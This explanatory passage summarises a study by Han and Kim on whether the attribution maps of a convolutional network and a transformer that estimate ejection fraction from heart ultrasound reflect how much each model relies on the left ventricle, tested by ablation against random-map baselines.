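If localization were a good substitute for reliance, a map should overlap more with the outlined region in cases where the model depends more on that region. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests this on heart ultrasound videos with two models, a convolutional network and a transformer. Both estimate the *ejection fraction*, the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat.

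Real maps are not spread evenly over the image, so Han and Kim measured the chance level by scoring random maps the same way as real ones. On average, 16.4% of a random map's highlighted area fell on the ventricle in adults and 12.4% in children, whose ventricles fill less of the image. In adults, the convolutional network's maps overlapped the ventricle 4.20 times as much as chance, and the transformer's 3.55 times as much.

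The researchers measured reliance by replacing the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan, and comparing the effect with that of replacing an equally large area outside the ventricle. Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's estimate six times as much as replacing the other area did, but changed the transformer's estimate only twice as much.

Han and Kim conclude that overlap greatly understates the difference between the models. That comparison is loose because overlap and reliance need not grow in proportion, and the two models' maps came from different explanation methods. Their case-by-case results are stronger evidence. They labelled the cases in which each model depended most on the ventricle and tested whether those cases also had more overlap. Overlap identified them with an AUC of 0.67 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer,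 where 0.50 is guessing. For the transformer, high overlap with the ventricle therefore gave almost no indication that the model had relied on the ventricle more than usual.

Tests of reliance can also mislead. Experts had outlined the ventricle in only two frames of each video. When Han and Kim replaced it in just those two, the transformer's estimate changed no more than when they replaced the control area, because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. From that test alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the ventricle.

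In 62% of the transformer's cases, even replacing the ventricle in every frame had no appreciable effect beyond the control, and neither did replacing the highlighted area outside it. The maps in these cases still overlapped the ventricle 3.39 times as much as expected by chance, nearly as much as in the full set. The model may have ignored both regions, or either one may have been enough for its estimate. Replacing both at once would help distinguish these possibilities.
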